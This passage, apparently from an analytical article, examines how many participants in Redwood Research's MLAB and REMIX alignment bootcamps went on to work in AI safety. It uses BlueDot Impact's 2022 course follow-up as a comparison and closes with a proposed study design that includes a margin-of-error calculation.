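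| Chris MacLeod | Developed the curriculum for MLAB and REMIX | Nonprofits: METR, FAR.AI |
| Max Nadeau | Helped organise MLAB and REMIX | Grantmaking: Open Philanthropy |

None of the eight is on staff at a government AI institute. Segerie comes closest, through his evaluations for the EU, and is the only one with a documented university teaching post.

Only four of the eight people in the table were participants. If the second run filled its 40 places, the two bootcamps had about 68 participants, so the table covers about 6 per cent of them. These four are unlikely to be typical, because people who work on AI safety have more reason to mention an alignment bootcamp in a biography than people who returned to web development. Segerie's CV shows that even people who stayed in the field may stop mentioning MLAB once they have more impressive things to list.

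### How a count can exceed an effect

No one appears to have published a systematic follow-up of MLAB or REMIX participants, and Redwood's MLAB page has no information on graduates' careers. The closest thing to an overall figure is Shlegeris's remark in the podcast that many participants, "maybe the majority", now work on AI safety. He added that many of them would have done so without MLAB.

A majority would be at least 15 of the 28 people in the first run, or at least 35 of the roughly 68 in both runs. Shlegeris was speaking from memory and may well be right about the majority, but his own caveat is harder to resolve.

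BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, tried to address that problem for a 2022 alignment course. It had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. It first used their application forms to estimate how many already worked in AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the former students and searched their professional profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of such work.

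| Group | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Working on AI safety at the follow-up | 123 | 36% |
| Already doing so when admitted | 18 | 5% |
| Increase | 105 | 31% |
| Had planned to enter the field when they applied | 85 | 25% |
| Had expressed no interest in such a career | 20 | 6% |

BlueDot concluded that about 20 people wouldn't have been working on AI safety without the course, about a sixth of the raw count of 123. BlueDot also thought the course had helped the other 85 find suitable jobs sooner and do better in them, but didn't estimate the size of that effect.

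Even the figure of 20 is a judgement by BlueDot, which ran the course. ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and many people first became interested in AI safety then. BlueDot also didn't keep reliable attendance records in 2022, so some of the 123 may have skipped much of the course. On the other hand, some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course, in which case 20 is too low. A comparison with the 108 applicants who didn't get a place would have helped, but BlueDot didn't report one.

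If the same ratio held for MLAB, only two or three of the first run's 15 graduates in AI safety would have entered the field because of the program. The number could be lower, because Redwood chose people who already wanted to work on alignment. But bringing in newcomers was the smaller part of what Shlegeris wanted from MLAB. A count like BlueDot's 20 leaves out people who would have joined the field anyway but run better experiments because of MLAB.

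### What a follow-up would need

A follow-up study of MLAB would have to start from a complete list of participants, with teaching assistants listed separately. Otherwise it would mostly find people still in touch with Redwood, who are the most likely to have stayed in the field.

It would also have to report how many people replied. Suppose 20 of the 28 participants in the first run answered a survey, and 14 of those 20 (70 per cent) worked on AI safety. The share of all 28 could then be anywhere from 50 per cent, if none of the other eight worked on AI safety, to 79 per cent, if all of them did. Searching online for the people who didn't reply, as BlueDot did, would narrow that range.

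Finally, it would need a comparison group. Redwood could use its online test scores to identify applicants who narrowly missed a place, but would have to check that they had been as keen on alignment as the people it admitted. Researchers could then compare how many in each group entered the field, how long that took and what kind of work they did. They should count capabilities jobs separately.

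The small numbers would still limit what anyone could learn. Suppose 16 of the 28 participants in the first run now work on AI safety, compared with 11 of 28 similar applicants who didn't get in. The difference is 18 percentage points, which would be a large effect for a three-week course. The usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 28 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 28) ≈ 0.26

The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to +44 points. With the same rates and 68 people in each group, the range would be +1 to +34 points, which would narrowly rule out no effect.

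One researcher, spending an hour per person, could look up 68 participants and 68 rejected applicants in less than four weeks. Redwood could protect their privacy by publishing only the totals.
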